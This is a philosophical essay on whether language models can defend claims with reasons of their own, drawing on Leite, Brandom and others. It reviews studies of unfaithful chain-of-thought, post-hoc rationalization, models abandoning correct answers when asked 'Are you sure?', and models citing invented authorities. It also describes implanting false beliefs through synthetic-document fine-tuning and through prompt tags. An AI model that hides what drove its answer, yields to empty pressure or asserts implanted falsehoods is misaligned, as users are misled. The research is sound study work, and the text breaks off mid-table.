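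Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two tests for rationalization. The first is whether Dana would have kept her conclusion if these justifications had not been available, even if she had found no others. The second is whether she would have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money. Neither test is conclusive, because someone with several good reasons would also keep her conclusion after losing one, and a rationalizer sometimes happens to find an excellent argument. They also stress that looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is often legitimate. For example, a reader who distrusts a study by ice cream manufacturers that found ice cream prolongs life may reasonably look for flaws in it.

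Leite's clause gives a different result from Brandom's in the juror's case. Suppose she convicted because of the defendant's face, but has since considered the evidence and would now acquit if it were discredited. The evidence has become her reason, even though it wasn't when she voted. If she would still vote to convict after the evidence was discredited, it is not her reason, even if she cites it sincerely.

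Some philosophers deny that a reason must explain a belief in order to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer. A card reading convinces the lawyer that his client is innocent of a murder. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and he recognises that the argument is sound. But the crime is so horrible that only his faith in the cards can overcome his desire to believe that the police have the right man. Lehrer thinks that the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees because the lawyer's faith in the cards is all that produces the belief, and Leite's clause supports Goldman.

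The clause also gives Leite's opponents a reply to his argument about declared reasons. They can say that when the teacher sincerely cites her atlas, the atlas normally begins to help sustain her belief, and this is why she must respond when her colleague discredits it. Whether her belief is justified would then depend on a psychological fact. Her declaration helped bring that fact about, but someone could describe it without mentioning conversation. Leite shows that defending a belief can change its basis, which a pure spectator's report could not do, but it is less clear that he shows that being justified consists in the ability to defend the belief.

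### Perrine's objections

Perrine argues that Leite's account is wrong about which claims may end a conversation. In the telephone example, the sister really is unhappy, the mother is honest, and the woman has formed her belief responsibly. So she is correct and responsible in thinking there is no reason to doubt that her sister is unhappy. By Leite's definition she could have ended the conversation there, yet her spouse's first question was proper. Leite says in a footnote that readers can understand the case this way but should not. Perrine replies that this is the natural reading, and that Leite doesn't say what would have to be different.

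Perrine adds a second example in case the telephone example has too little detail to settle the matter. Someone carefully studies his state's tax law, comes to know it well, and learns that houses built between 1962 and 1975 don't qualify for a certain tax break. There is no reason to doubt this, but a friend who needs help with his taxes may still properly ask him why he believes it. Leite distinguishes breaking the rules of conversation from deserving criticism for it, so he could say that the friend breaks a rule but has an excuse. Perrine answers that the friend hasn't broken any rule.

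This objection seems right about the account as Leite states it. He might repair it by letting when a conversation can end depend on what the listener can already see or take for granted. The spouse can assume that a woman recognises her own mother's voice, but the friend knows nothing about the research into tax law. The repair would change Leite's view little, because he already allows that a belief must meet stricter standards than a conversation does. As Perrine notes, a speaker who need not defend a terminating claim to anyone else must still be able to justify it to herself.

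That requirement leads to Perrine's second objection. Selina has three beliefs, *p*, *q* and *r*, and each is a good reason for the others. Alone in her room, she makes *q* her reason for *p*, and then makes *r* her reason for *q*. She must now be able to give a reason for *r*, but using either *p* or *q* would make her reasoning circular. If she had more beliefs, the same problem would arise later.

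Leite can point out that a belief may be justified before its holder has settled on any reason for it, so Selina had no problem until she began working through her reasons. Perrine replies that people often do work through their reasons in this way, and a theory should not imply that they lose their justification by doing so. It also doesn't help to say that Selina is entitled to leave *q* without a reason, because she may still give one, just as a diner who is entitled not to order a starter may still order one.

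Leite responds that Selina can defend *r* by saying that there is no reason to doubt it. If she has to defend that too, she can say that there is no reason to doubt that there is no reason to doubt it, and so on for as long as necessary. She need not have thought any of this beforehand. Perrine objects that a finite mind can't have infinitely many separate dispositions to produce such replies, and that the replies soon become too complex to understand. Leite suggests that Selina could say "there's no reason to doubt *that*" each time, but Perrine answers that she would still have to work out what "that" refers to.

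A further worry is whether each step supports the one before, and Perrine considers Leite's reply to it his strongest. He argues that if there is no reason to doubt *r*, then there is no reason to doubt that claim either, because any such reason would also be a reason to doubt *r*. Perrine still doubts that the absence of reasons against a belief is a reason for it. It might be one for someone who has looked for such reasons. A geographer who searches for surveys that contradict the Chimborazo figure and finds none has learned something, but she learns it at the first step, and the later steps add nothing. A language model could print thousands of such steps without giving the user any more reason to believe the claim.

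### Leite's conditions and the Chimborazo claim

Everest is higher above sea level than Chimborazo, which counts against the claim that Chimborazo's summit is farther from the Earth's center, even though the equatorial bulge outweighs the difference. The model therefore has to defend the claim with a reason. It gives the two surveyed distances, which clearly support the claim.

Whether there is reason to doubt those distances depends partly on how the model got them. If it retrieved the published survey, there is probably no reason to doubt them. If it produced the figures from memory on a subject where it often invents them, its poor record is a reason to doubt them, so it fails Leite's condition even if the figures are correct and neither the model nor the user knows about the record.

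The model must also be responsible in taking the figures to be beyond doubt. A model without search tools can compare the figures with one another and with what the user has said, and nobody can reasonably expect much more. A model has less excuse if it can search but doesn't, even though the user is about to rely on the answer. In either case, the user might still challenge the figures because, like the friend with the tax question, the user can't see where they came from.

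The model does better than the man with the moles when the user asks why the bulge matters, because it can explain how the bulge makes up for Everest's greater height. But it could give this explanation without having used it to reach the answer. The remaining conditions are that the model believes its reasons, offers them sincerely and does not hold its claim for some other, bad reason.

### Reasoning before a verdict and justification after it

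Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare this reasoning with the justification the model gives afterwards. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) makes this comparison for nine models and 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer.

For each dilemma, the researchers separated the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification that came with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the main type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences, and wrote the critical questions that this type of argument invites. The model under test answered the questions about each text separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored the answers on whether the claims were reasonable to believe, relevant, and sufficient grounds for the conclusion. In 89.6% of cases, the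 two judges agreed about whether a defence had failed, and people decided the remaining cases.

GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so the comparison covered the other eight models. All eight defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their later justification. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning scored higher by an average of 0.035 for how reasonable its claims were and 0.027 for their grounds. The type of argument also changed between the two texts in about 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications, while arguments that weighed actions against values became less common. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models recast their reasons in whatever form is easiest to defend in a short answer.

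A model that decides based on a value and then defends its verdict by citing the verdict's consequences looks rather like the juror. But some of the mismatches may come from the method. One judge model did all the classifying, so it may have labelled similar arguments differently, and it recorded only the most prominent type of argument in each text, even though a text could contain several. The advantage of the earlier reasoning is also uncertain, because a model defending its reasoning could see both the reasoning and the justification, while a model defending its justification could see only that. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "reasoning" was a summary the provider generated.

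Henselmans and colleagues did not test whether changing the reasons would change the verdict. They found that the two texts often differ and that models can defend both reasonably well, but their results don't show which text, if either, explains the verdict.

When a defence fell short, the model had usually hedged its claim with words such as "might" and "perhaps". It contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument in only 2.1% of all defences. Leite would want to know whether the hedging was a proper response to weak reasons or a way of avoiding the question, but the scoring could not distinguish the two.

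### Whether the stated reasons drive the answer

A simpler experiment comes close to the Chimborazo example. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The arguments can't both have been good, and preliminary evidence suggests that a bias towards "yes" or "no" produced the answers. This happened up to 13% of the time, but much less often in models trained to reason at length, with rates of 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on.

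The written reasoning may omit what produced the answer more often than these low rates suggest, because comparing the two questions exposes an influence only when it leads to a contradiction. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports another kind of experiment, in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Models usually adopted the suggested answer and gave other reasons for it, though they would often have answered differently without the suggestion.

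The planted answers are probably the better guide to what happens under challenge, because a user who says "No, it's Everest" is also suggesting an answer. If the model switches to Everest and explains that it is the highest mountain, that reason may have had little to do with the switch.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer. When the answer changed, the model wrote reasoning for the new one, sometimes from invented premises and sometimes from premises that did not support it. In these cases the model, much like Dana, supplied an argument for a conclusion that was already fixed, though nothing in the experiment shows that the model wanted anything.

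However, written reasoning sometimes contributes to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, although models sometimes keep writing long after they have reached one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task, and tests that role by inserting errors into the reasoning and observing their effects. Someone multiplying large numbers on paper relies on her written steps, whereas someone naming the capital of France doesn't need any. "Which summit is farthest from the centre of the Earth?" is probably closer to the second case, because a model can recall the answer from its training and add the arithmetic afterwards.

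Recalling an answer is an acceptable way for a person or a model to reach it. Leite allows a belief to be justified before its holder has made anything her reason for it, so a model that recalled the answer about Chimborazo need not have calculated it first. But the model must be able to adopt the calculation as its reason when someone asks for one, and it should not claim that it found the answer by calculating.

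### What would make a reason the model's own

For Leite, the fact that a model wrote its justification afterwards doesn't prove that it is rationalizing. That depends mainly on whether the reason helps to sustain the answer once the model has declared it. In a chat model, a reason clearly can do this, because it becomes part of the transcript and so part of the input to the next reply.

But a model may stick to an answer merely because it has already given it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's own earlier answer affected its next ones in experiments on 22 models. It calls this effect "self-commitment", which differs from both commitment as a public status, in Brandom's sense, and a considered stand, in Leite's. Schwitzgebel and Ellis list overcommitment to what one said yesterday among the factors that distort people's reasoning. A model that keeps saying "Chimborazo"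 only because it has said so before isn't holding to the claim for the reasons it states.

A user also can't settle the matter by asking the model why it answered as it did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying a teenager's writing, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model's. Yet it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts without being told the answer. Because the sessions were separate, it could not have learned from its explanations, but its ability to describe the bias had not prevented it from making biased judgments.

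A better method is to change the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to mistakes that models make in ordinary use. Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short piece of code that picks a random number. It gave the range as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. If the model had defended its answer by claiming to have followed the arithmetic, that reason would not have explained the answer.

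The names caused the model's mistake, but they were not its reason in Leite's sense, because it did not offer them as support. A cause of a belief isn't necessarily a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man is startled to see Sylvia, spills his tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia led to this belief, but it isn't his reason for it. Similarly, "Are you sure?" can cause a model to withdraw its answer without giving it a reason to.

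For the claim about Chimborazo, a researcher could run the conversation many times, slightly varying what the user says after the model has given its reasons. In some runs, the user could present good evidence that the survey was wrong and that sea level is no farther from the Earth's centre at Chimborazo than at Everest. The evidence has to undermine both reasons because either alone would support the answer. If the model's answer depends on the reasons it gave, the model should then withdraw the answer or find a better reason. In other runs, the user could sound annoyed or say that he prefers Everest, which should not change the answer. The model should also apply the same reason to other cases, for instance by concluding that a 6,000 m summit on the equator is farther from the centre than a 7,000 m summit halfway to the North Pole.

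Models may also be able to learn which of their reasons matter. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change their behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of cases not in the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. Still, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations help people predict how the models will answer related questions, so the explanations are often informative even when incomplete.

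A model that passed these tests would plausibly meet Leite's explanatory condition. Its stated reasons would affect its answer, and it would apply them consistently and respond when they failed. But Leite also requires the defender to believe the reasons she gives. A philosopher who denies that models have beliefs could accept all these results and still deny that the model meets this requirement.

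## Whether the defender must believe what it defends

Leite requires a defender to believe what she says, whereas in Brandom's game a liar is as answerable as an honest speaker. A language model without beliefs might therefore do well under Brandom's rules but never meet Leite's requirement. People also argue for things they don't believe, often without misleading anyone.

### Advocates and devil's advocates

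A barrister may argue that her client was at home on the night of a burglary while suspecting that he wasn't. A geography teacher may play devil's advocate and tell her class that Everest's summit is the farthest from the Earth's centre, to see whether anyone can prove her wrong. Both have to answer challenges, and both may do it well without believing what they defend. Chat models will argue either side of most questions on request.

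A person can be committed to a claim in attitude, by believing it, or in dialogue, by asserting it. She makes the first commitment only to herself and the second to other people, and the second is close to commitment in Brandom's sense. She can have either one without the other. The teacher asserts Everest but believes Chimborazo, so she is committed to Everest only in dialogue and to Chimborazo only in attitude. A pupil who works out the answer and keeps quiet is committed only in attitude. The rule against lying requires people to make the two commitments agree, and it is needed because they sometimes don't.

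Rescorla's rule and Brandom's scorekeeping cover only commitments in dialogue. Williams and Annis also require a commitment in attitude, because their tests apply to beliefs. Leite further requires the two commitments to match, both for the claim and for the reasons offered to support it.

### Groups that accept what no member believes

A committee can defend a view that nobody on it holds, even if every member is honest. Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification* describes Raul Hakli's example of weather forecasters who agree on a forecast that none of them believes. Hakli (2011) treats such a view as an acceptance rather than a belief. Members can accept a claim without believing it, as The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* explains, but accepting it commits them to acting as if it were true.

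Hakli thinks this changes what justification requires. People can't choose their beliefs, and a belief may be justified even if its holder can give no reasons for it. An acceptance is voluntary, so whoever adopts it should be able to say why. He therefore applies a dialectical account to acceptances but need not apply it to ordinary beliefs. As the philosopher Jennifer Lackey words his condition, a group is justified if it can defend its view against reasonable challenges, using reasons that its members can jointly accept and that count as support by the wider community's standards. Challengers can always question those reasons too, so no defence is final, but Hakli doesn't think this leads to a strong form of relativism.

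This seems to be the dialectical account most favorable to a defender without beliefs. A language model can use a claim as a premise, draw consequences from it and answer objections to it, which is much of what acceptance involves. However, the forecasters could have chosen a different forecast, and it is unclear what in a model corresponds to that choice.

Lackey objects that accounts like Hakli's let groups become justified at will. In her example, everyone who runs the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. For financial and legal reasons, they refuse to accept that evidence as a reason for the company to put warnings on its cigarettes. In another version, they jointly accept that the scientists are all liars. If a group's reasons are whatever its members agree to accept, the company seems justified in thinking that its products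 need no warnings.

Schwengerer replies that a group's justification also depends on the evidence it should have. In an example he borrows, a physicist stops listening whenever a colleague mentions evidence against his favourite theory. Everything the physicist has heard may support the theory, but he isn't justified in believing it, because he should have heard the evidence against it too. Similarly, Philip Morris should take the medical studies into account because its own members know about them.

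Hakli's condition may handle the example better than Lackey suggests, since it requires the group to answer reasonable challenges. A doctor could confront the company with the studies, and few outsiders would think "the scientists are liars" a successful defence. In any case, the fault can't be the members' lack of belief, because the weather forecasters don't believe their forecast either. Philip Morris is at fault for leaving out evidence that its members know to be good.

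### What insincerity spoils

Insincerity doesn't weaken the support for a claim. The survey supports the claim about Chimborazo whether the person citing the survey believes the claim, doubts it or has never thought about it.

A speaker can defend a claim successfully without having a justified belief in it. A barrister who wins her case while doubting her client's innocence has no justified belief that he is innocent, because she doesn't believe it. She may still be entitled to assert his innocence in court, and Brandom's scorekeepers could restore that entitlement each time she answers a challenge well.

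The listener may have the most to lose if a defender doesn't believe what it defends. When a stationmaster says that the last train leaves at 22:40, a passenger who can't see the timetable assumes he believes it and is in a position to know. If the stationmaster is only testing the microphone, the passenger has no right to rely on the announcement, even if it happens to be true. But a passenger who can see the timetable doesn't need to know what the stationmaster believes.

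This last case suggests an argument that a defender's insincerity does not undermine the exchange of challenges itself. A challenger can question every premise and every step without knowing what the defender thinks. If he had to establish her sincerity first, the conversation would be about her mind rather than her position. Devil's advocates are useful because they will defend a position that nobody else wants to defend. When one of them makes a true and relevant point, objecting that she doesn't believe it does not rebut the point.

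But the argument holds only if the challenger knows everything relevant, and he usually doesn't, because the defender chooses what to mention. A sincere defender who remembers a survey that contradicts the one she cited has a reason to bring it up, since she wants to believe what is true. A barrister mentions only what helps her client. Courts make up for this by giving the other side a barrister too, and everyone present knows that neither is giving her own opinion. A chat user has no opposing barrister unless he asks for one, and he probably assumes that the model isn't acting as a barrister.

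This is a strong reason for suspicion, but it doesn't quite show that a defender must believe the claim. The teacher defends a claim she doesn't believe, but she does no harm if she concedes as soon as a pupil mentions the equatorial bulge. A fanatic who believes every word and would say the same whatever anyone told him does far more damage to the exchange. The defender needs to disclose what she knows and let a good challenge change the outcome, and believing the claim makes her more likely to do both but doesn't guarantee that she will.

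### Rationalizers as pretenders

Leite's rationalizer sincerely offers reasons that don't explain her belief, whereas D'Cruz, in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, thinks that rationalizers are pretending. In his example, a journal returns Fred's paper with a painstaking list of its faults. Fred tells himself that the paper is too original for the referees, that nobody could be expected to read all the literature, and that the referees are lazy or want to steal his ideas.

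Fred's reasons have to be plausible, but they don't have to be true, and he favours ones that are hard to check. He couldn't blame the rejection on his choice of font, for instance, because even he would find that silly. D'Cruz therefore denies that Fred is a biased inquirer. A biased inquirer wants to know the truth but goes about it badly, whereas Fred settled on his conclusion before he started. D'Cruz compares him with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who seems to be conveying information but only wants to make an impression. Fred does this to himself as well as to others.

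If D'Cruz is right, Fred fails Leite's sincerity requirement as well as the requirement that his reasons explain his belief. Other rationalizers may not be like him. Dana, who kept the $20 bill, accepted her excuses at least for the moment. But Fred's case shows that an exchange can go wrong even when the defender replies to every challenge, because his friends learn from his answers only how good he is at making his conclusion plausible.

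Fred conceals an aim, but we need not suppose that a language model does, even though its training may reward replies that people find convincing. *The Polite Liar* (2025) criticizes models without assuming a hidden aim. When a model with no access to a calendar states that a meeting is at 3 PM, it presents itself as being in a position to know. The paper argues that training on human ratings makes models do this systematically, because it rewards politeness to users and ignores whether the model has any justification. The fault in this example, though, is that the model lacks grounds for the claim, whether or not it believes it. The same criticism would apply to a secretary who sincerely guessed the time, but not to a model that could read the calendar.

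### Whether a machine can assert anything

Many object that machines can't assert anything because assertion requires beliefs and intentions, which chatbots lack. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) notes that not everyone accepts this, and adds that apologies are harder for a machine than assertions, because a speaker who apologises needs a certain social standing and must believe that she herself is at fault. If so, a model that says "I apologise for the confusion" and withdraws its answer about Chimborazo may have retracted an assertion without apologising for it.

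Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks the objection from belief achieves too little. Its opponents can agree that models have no beliefs, call their output "quasi-assertion", and insist that people learn from it just as they learn from assertions. He quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who imagine the same announcement made over an airport loudspeaker, once by an employee and once by a computer. The message has the same function in both cases, and passengers gain knowledge from it for the same reason. Freiman and Miller ask why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion.

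Almotahari's own argument doesn't depend on belief. He uses "assertion" as a technical term for giving one's word as part of a shared inquiry, which is how people pass on knowledge when everything goes well. Assertion in this sense requires cooperation, as the philosopher Paul Grice understood it, and cooperation requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect. This is a speaker's disposition to give proper weight to her partner's conversational goal and to speak accordingly. For example, if the goal is to find out which summit is farthest from the Earth's centre, she tries to give a true and relevant answer.

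Almotahari argues that present language models lack discursive respect by asking what people owe them. Someone who benefits from a partner's respect in a joint activity and doesn't return it is free riding. So if models had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe it to them too. But a user who closes the window in the middle of a reply owes the model nothing, while a person who walks off when someone is in the middle of a sentence owes an explanation or an apology. Almotahari concludes that present models have no discursive respect, and so can't cooperate in Grice's sense or make assertions. He suggests that people owe them nothing because conversational rudeness can't harm them, whereas it can harm a person by making her feel small.

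The weak step is the inference that if users owe a model no courtesy, the model lacks the disposition that makes a speaker worth listening to. Suppose a model reliably worked out what each user wanted to know and answered truthfully, but nothing could harm it. Users might owe it no courtesy, yet it would have that disposition. Almotahari would say that this isn't respect, or even a substitute for it, because respect of this kind gives its holder a claim to be respected in return. He may be right, but that claim doesn't help the listener. By his own account, a listener's justification suffers when she discovers that the speaker was indifferent to her goal. Discovering only that the speaker had no feelings to hurt wouldn't have that effect.

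His reply to Freiman and Miller has a similar problem. He says passengers learn from the computer in a different way because it isn't cooperating with them, but he sets aside the case of an employee who reads the announcement mindlessly. Many airport announcements are probably read that way, and passengers still catch their flights. Almotahari can accept this, since he allows that people may learn from models as they learn from clocks. His argument may then show that a model can't give anyone its word, but not that it can't state a claim and answer challenges to it, which is all Brandom's simplest game requires.

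Almotahari also doubts that models understand what it is for a sentence to be true. Someone who understands winning at chess knows which final positions count as wins and that players normally try to reach them. Similarly, he argues, understanding truth involves knowing how it should govern what people assert. Experiments can partly test whether models know this, because some sentences could be true even though nobody can sensibly assert them.

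### Moore's paradox in language models

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, though both halves may be true. G. E. Moore, who drew attention to such sentences, explained that a person who asserts something implies that she believes it. So the speaker of this sentence denies a belief she has just implied she holds.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise that it is odd to assert something while denying that you believe it. They told each model that a character called Robin had sincerely made one of 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and had added "but I don't believe that" (as in Moore's sentences), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models had to say whether she made sense. Overall, they accepted the "okay" sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions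 least often, the same ranking that people give.

Rewording Moore's sentences rarely made them more acceptable, but changing the situation did. In one story, a teacher asks Robin to read a claim aloud from a worksheet and add a comment of her own, so she can say the words without vouching for them. This story raised the models' acceptance of Moore's sentences by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. It raised acceptance of the "okay" sentences by only 6 and 15 points, so the models were distinguishing reading a claim aloud from asserting it, rather than simply accepting more of anything said in a classroom. For the same reason, the geography teacher could say "Everest's summit is the farthest, but I don't believe that" once her class knows she is playing devil's advocate.

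Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what Robin would likely say, depending on her evidence and beliefs. In one case, she has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models treated "the skywalk is not safe" as something she might say. Most models' answers fit the rule "assert only what you believe" better than the rule "assert only what you have justification for". This may accurately describe how people talk, but a speaker who followed the first rule alone would satisfy only half of what Leite asks.

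When the models had to infer Robin's state from one of Moore's sentences, they often chose states in which, by their own ratings, she wouldn't have said it. This happened more often when they reasoned before answering. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in their written reasoning in more than 89% of cases, so they may have been applying a rule they had read about.

The experiment used English templates and mostly open models of modest size, and larger models may do better. A more basic limit is that the models judged Robin's sentences, not their own. A model can know that assertion calls for belief without believing anything, just as an atheist can know what a prayer requires of a worshipper. The results weaken Almotahari's doubt about what models understand but leave open whether a model's own claims depend on anything like belief.

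### Internal signs of belief and the withdrawal of claims

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, examined whether a model's retraction of its own answer depends on what it believes. They gave three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which a model might answer "Hillary Clinton". They kept the wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong, for example by giving a different birthplace when asked separately. Then they let the model continue from its wrong answer to see whether it would retract the answer unprompted. Llama 3.1 8B did best, retracting about 26% of its mistakes on one set of questions, while Olmo 2 7B retracted only 1.5% on another.

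To find out why the models failed to retract most of their mistakes, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. The probe learned to separate right from wrong answers to unrelated quiz questions, and they then applied it to the models' own answers. It was poor at identifying wrong answers but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia interpret the probe as measuring what the model believes at that moment, which may differ from what it would say if asked separately. On this interpretation, the models failed to retract those mistakes because they briefly believed them.

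They then altered this internal state. They averaged the network's activity after correct answers and after incorrect answers and took the difference:

*v* = mean activity(correct) − mean activity(incorrect).

Adding a multiple of *v* at the last token of a new answer reduced retractions almost to zero. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70% of the time. In one version of the test, about half of the answers Llama withdrew after the subtraction were correct. The state therefore helps cause retractions, whether or not the answer is wrong.

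This is part of what a sincere defender needs, since what she stands by should depend on what she believes. But the steering experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study left out models trained to reason at length. No user challenged the answers either, so a model that backs down when asked "Are you sure?" may do so through a different mechanism.

It is also unclear which of the model's states counts as its belief, the one that lets "Hillary Clinton" stand or the one that supplies the right birthplace. D'Cruz discusses a human parallel from the philosopher Adam Elga. After reading studies showing that most people overrate themselves, Elga lowered his opinion of himself, but the change vanished as soon as he had to make dinner. He called this waffling. He wasn't lying at either time, and the model's mistake need not be insincere either. A user who wanted to rely on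 the answer would still prefer the one the model keeps after reconsidering.

### Facts that researchers have implanted

If beliefs are supposed to withstand challenge, researchers can give a model a new claim and see how well the model defends it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with 24 false claims, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from quite plausible, such as a report about a golfer's career, to absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

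Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers then train the target model on them. For comparison, they also put the claims into persuasive prompts without training the model.

In one test, the researchers challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned a false claim and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions that followed from it. Models that had the claim only from a prompt often gave it up. The trained models usually kept it unless it was absurd, and they often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented documents. In a separate test on a reasoning model, thinking longer made almost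 no difference.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to check whether the models represented the false claims as they represented true ones. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the trained falsehoods as true. But they did the same for falsehoods supplied only in a prompt, which the models often abandoned when challenged, so this classification is weak evidence of firm belief. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Even those detections don't prove disbelief, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents.

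The behaviour was not always consistent. The model with the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it. Like Elga, the model seemed to hold different views in different settings.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to adopt any claim that appeared between special tags in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims and tested it on new ones. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new claim without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 claims, it did so 86% of the time. In some replies, the model invented authorities to support the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated.

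A user then pushed back, first by asking "Are you sure?" and remarking that reliable sources disagreed, and then by saying that he had checked. These challenges are motivated, though he cites no particular source. The model maintained its claims more often than a model that had only been prompted, but less often than models trained on a single false claim. Its internal activity contained few traces of words such as "false" or "wrong", whereas the original model showed clear signs of rejecting the same claims.

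Further training that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tags made it look more as if it believed the claim. Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have learned only to stop mentioning where the claim came from. The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, and the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, so larger models and other claims might give different results.

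### A sincere defender with no good reason

Suppose someone used training to implant in a model the claim that Everest's summit is the farthest from the Earth's centre, and the training worked perfectly. The model would pass all these tests for sincerity, since it would use the claim in its calculations, defend it against challenges and show no internal sign of doubt. But it would make the claim because somebody had decided that it should, and the same method might have worked just as well to implant the same claim about Kilimanjaro.

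The thousands of documents that agree with this model don't give it a good reason, because they put it at best in the position of Williams's careful person with misleading evidence, whose grounds are bad. The model with tags in its prompt has a weaker excuse, since it has only one sentence in a prompt and the authorities it cites don't exist.

A user would do better with an insincere barrister than with either model. Suppose she privately believes the answer is Everest but has agreed to argue for Chimborazo, and she shows the user the real survey and the arithmetic. The user can check both, whereas a sincere model might cite a survey that nobody carried out. A defender's belief matters mainly because people's beliefs tend to respond to evidence. If a model dropped its claims in response to good challenges but not empty ones, its users would have most of what they want from sincerity, whether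 or not the model believed anything.

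## Whether models tell good challenges from empty ones

Users can't see whether a model believes what it says, but they can see how it responds to a challenge. Dialectical accounts disagree about which challenges call for an answer, but they all need a defender who gives up a claim when a challenge supplies a good reason to (a sound challenge) and keeps it when the challenge supplies none (an empty one). "Are you sure?" is normally empty, and so is a challenge that gives a false or irrelevant reason. Most experiments have used empty challenges, so researchers know more about whether models hold firm than about whether they yield when they should.

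### The "Are you sure?" experiments

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked models questions, challenged their answers with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", and recorded whether the answers changed. The models changed their answers about 46% of the time, according to Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, and accuracy fell by 17% on average because they abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

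In the same year, Boshi Wang and colleagues tried a harder test. Once a model had solved a problem correctly, they had ChatGPT play a user who argued for a wrong solution. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often accepted the wrong solution. How often ChatGPT did so had little to do with how reliably it found the right answer on repeated attempts, so it wasn't only giving up lucky guesses. But because the simulated user was always wrong, a model that rejected every challenge would have scored perfectly.

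Later papers disagree about whether an empty challenge ever helps. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that short replies partly explain this. When small models had too little space to finish reasoning, a single tendency governed both caving in and correcting mistakes. With more space, the two no longer followed a single tendency, and self-correction became the larger effect in most settings.

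That result complicates the norm a little. "Are you sure?" gives a geography teacher no reason to withdraw her answer, but it may prompt her to check her subtraction. If she finds a slip, she should change her answer because of the slip, not because of the question. A count of changed answers doesn't distinguish these corrections from capitulation unless the researchers know which original answers were right.

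### Six kinds of disagreement

Alnasser and colleagues tested how models respond to more varied objections. They wrote 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. They paired each question with whichever of six types of challenge suited it, and gave each challenge a mild, a medium and a strong wording. This produced 2,310 scenarios and, from 14 models, 32,340 replies. They kept each model's first answer to a question fixed so that only the challenge varied.

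The distinction between bare and motivated challenges isn't theirs, but it fits their six types fairly well.

| Challenge type | Example | Bare or motivated? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or source | "That's baseless." | Bare in effect: it complains that support is missing, and giving some answers it |
| Factual correction | "That's completely false." | Motivated, because it contradicts the claim, though without evidence |
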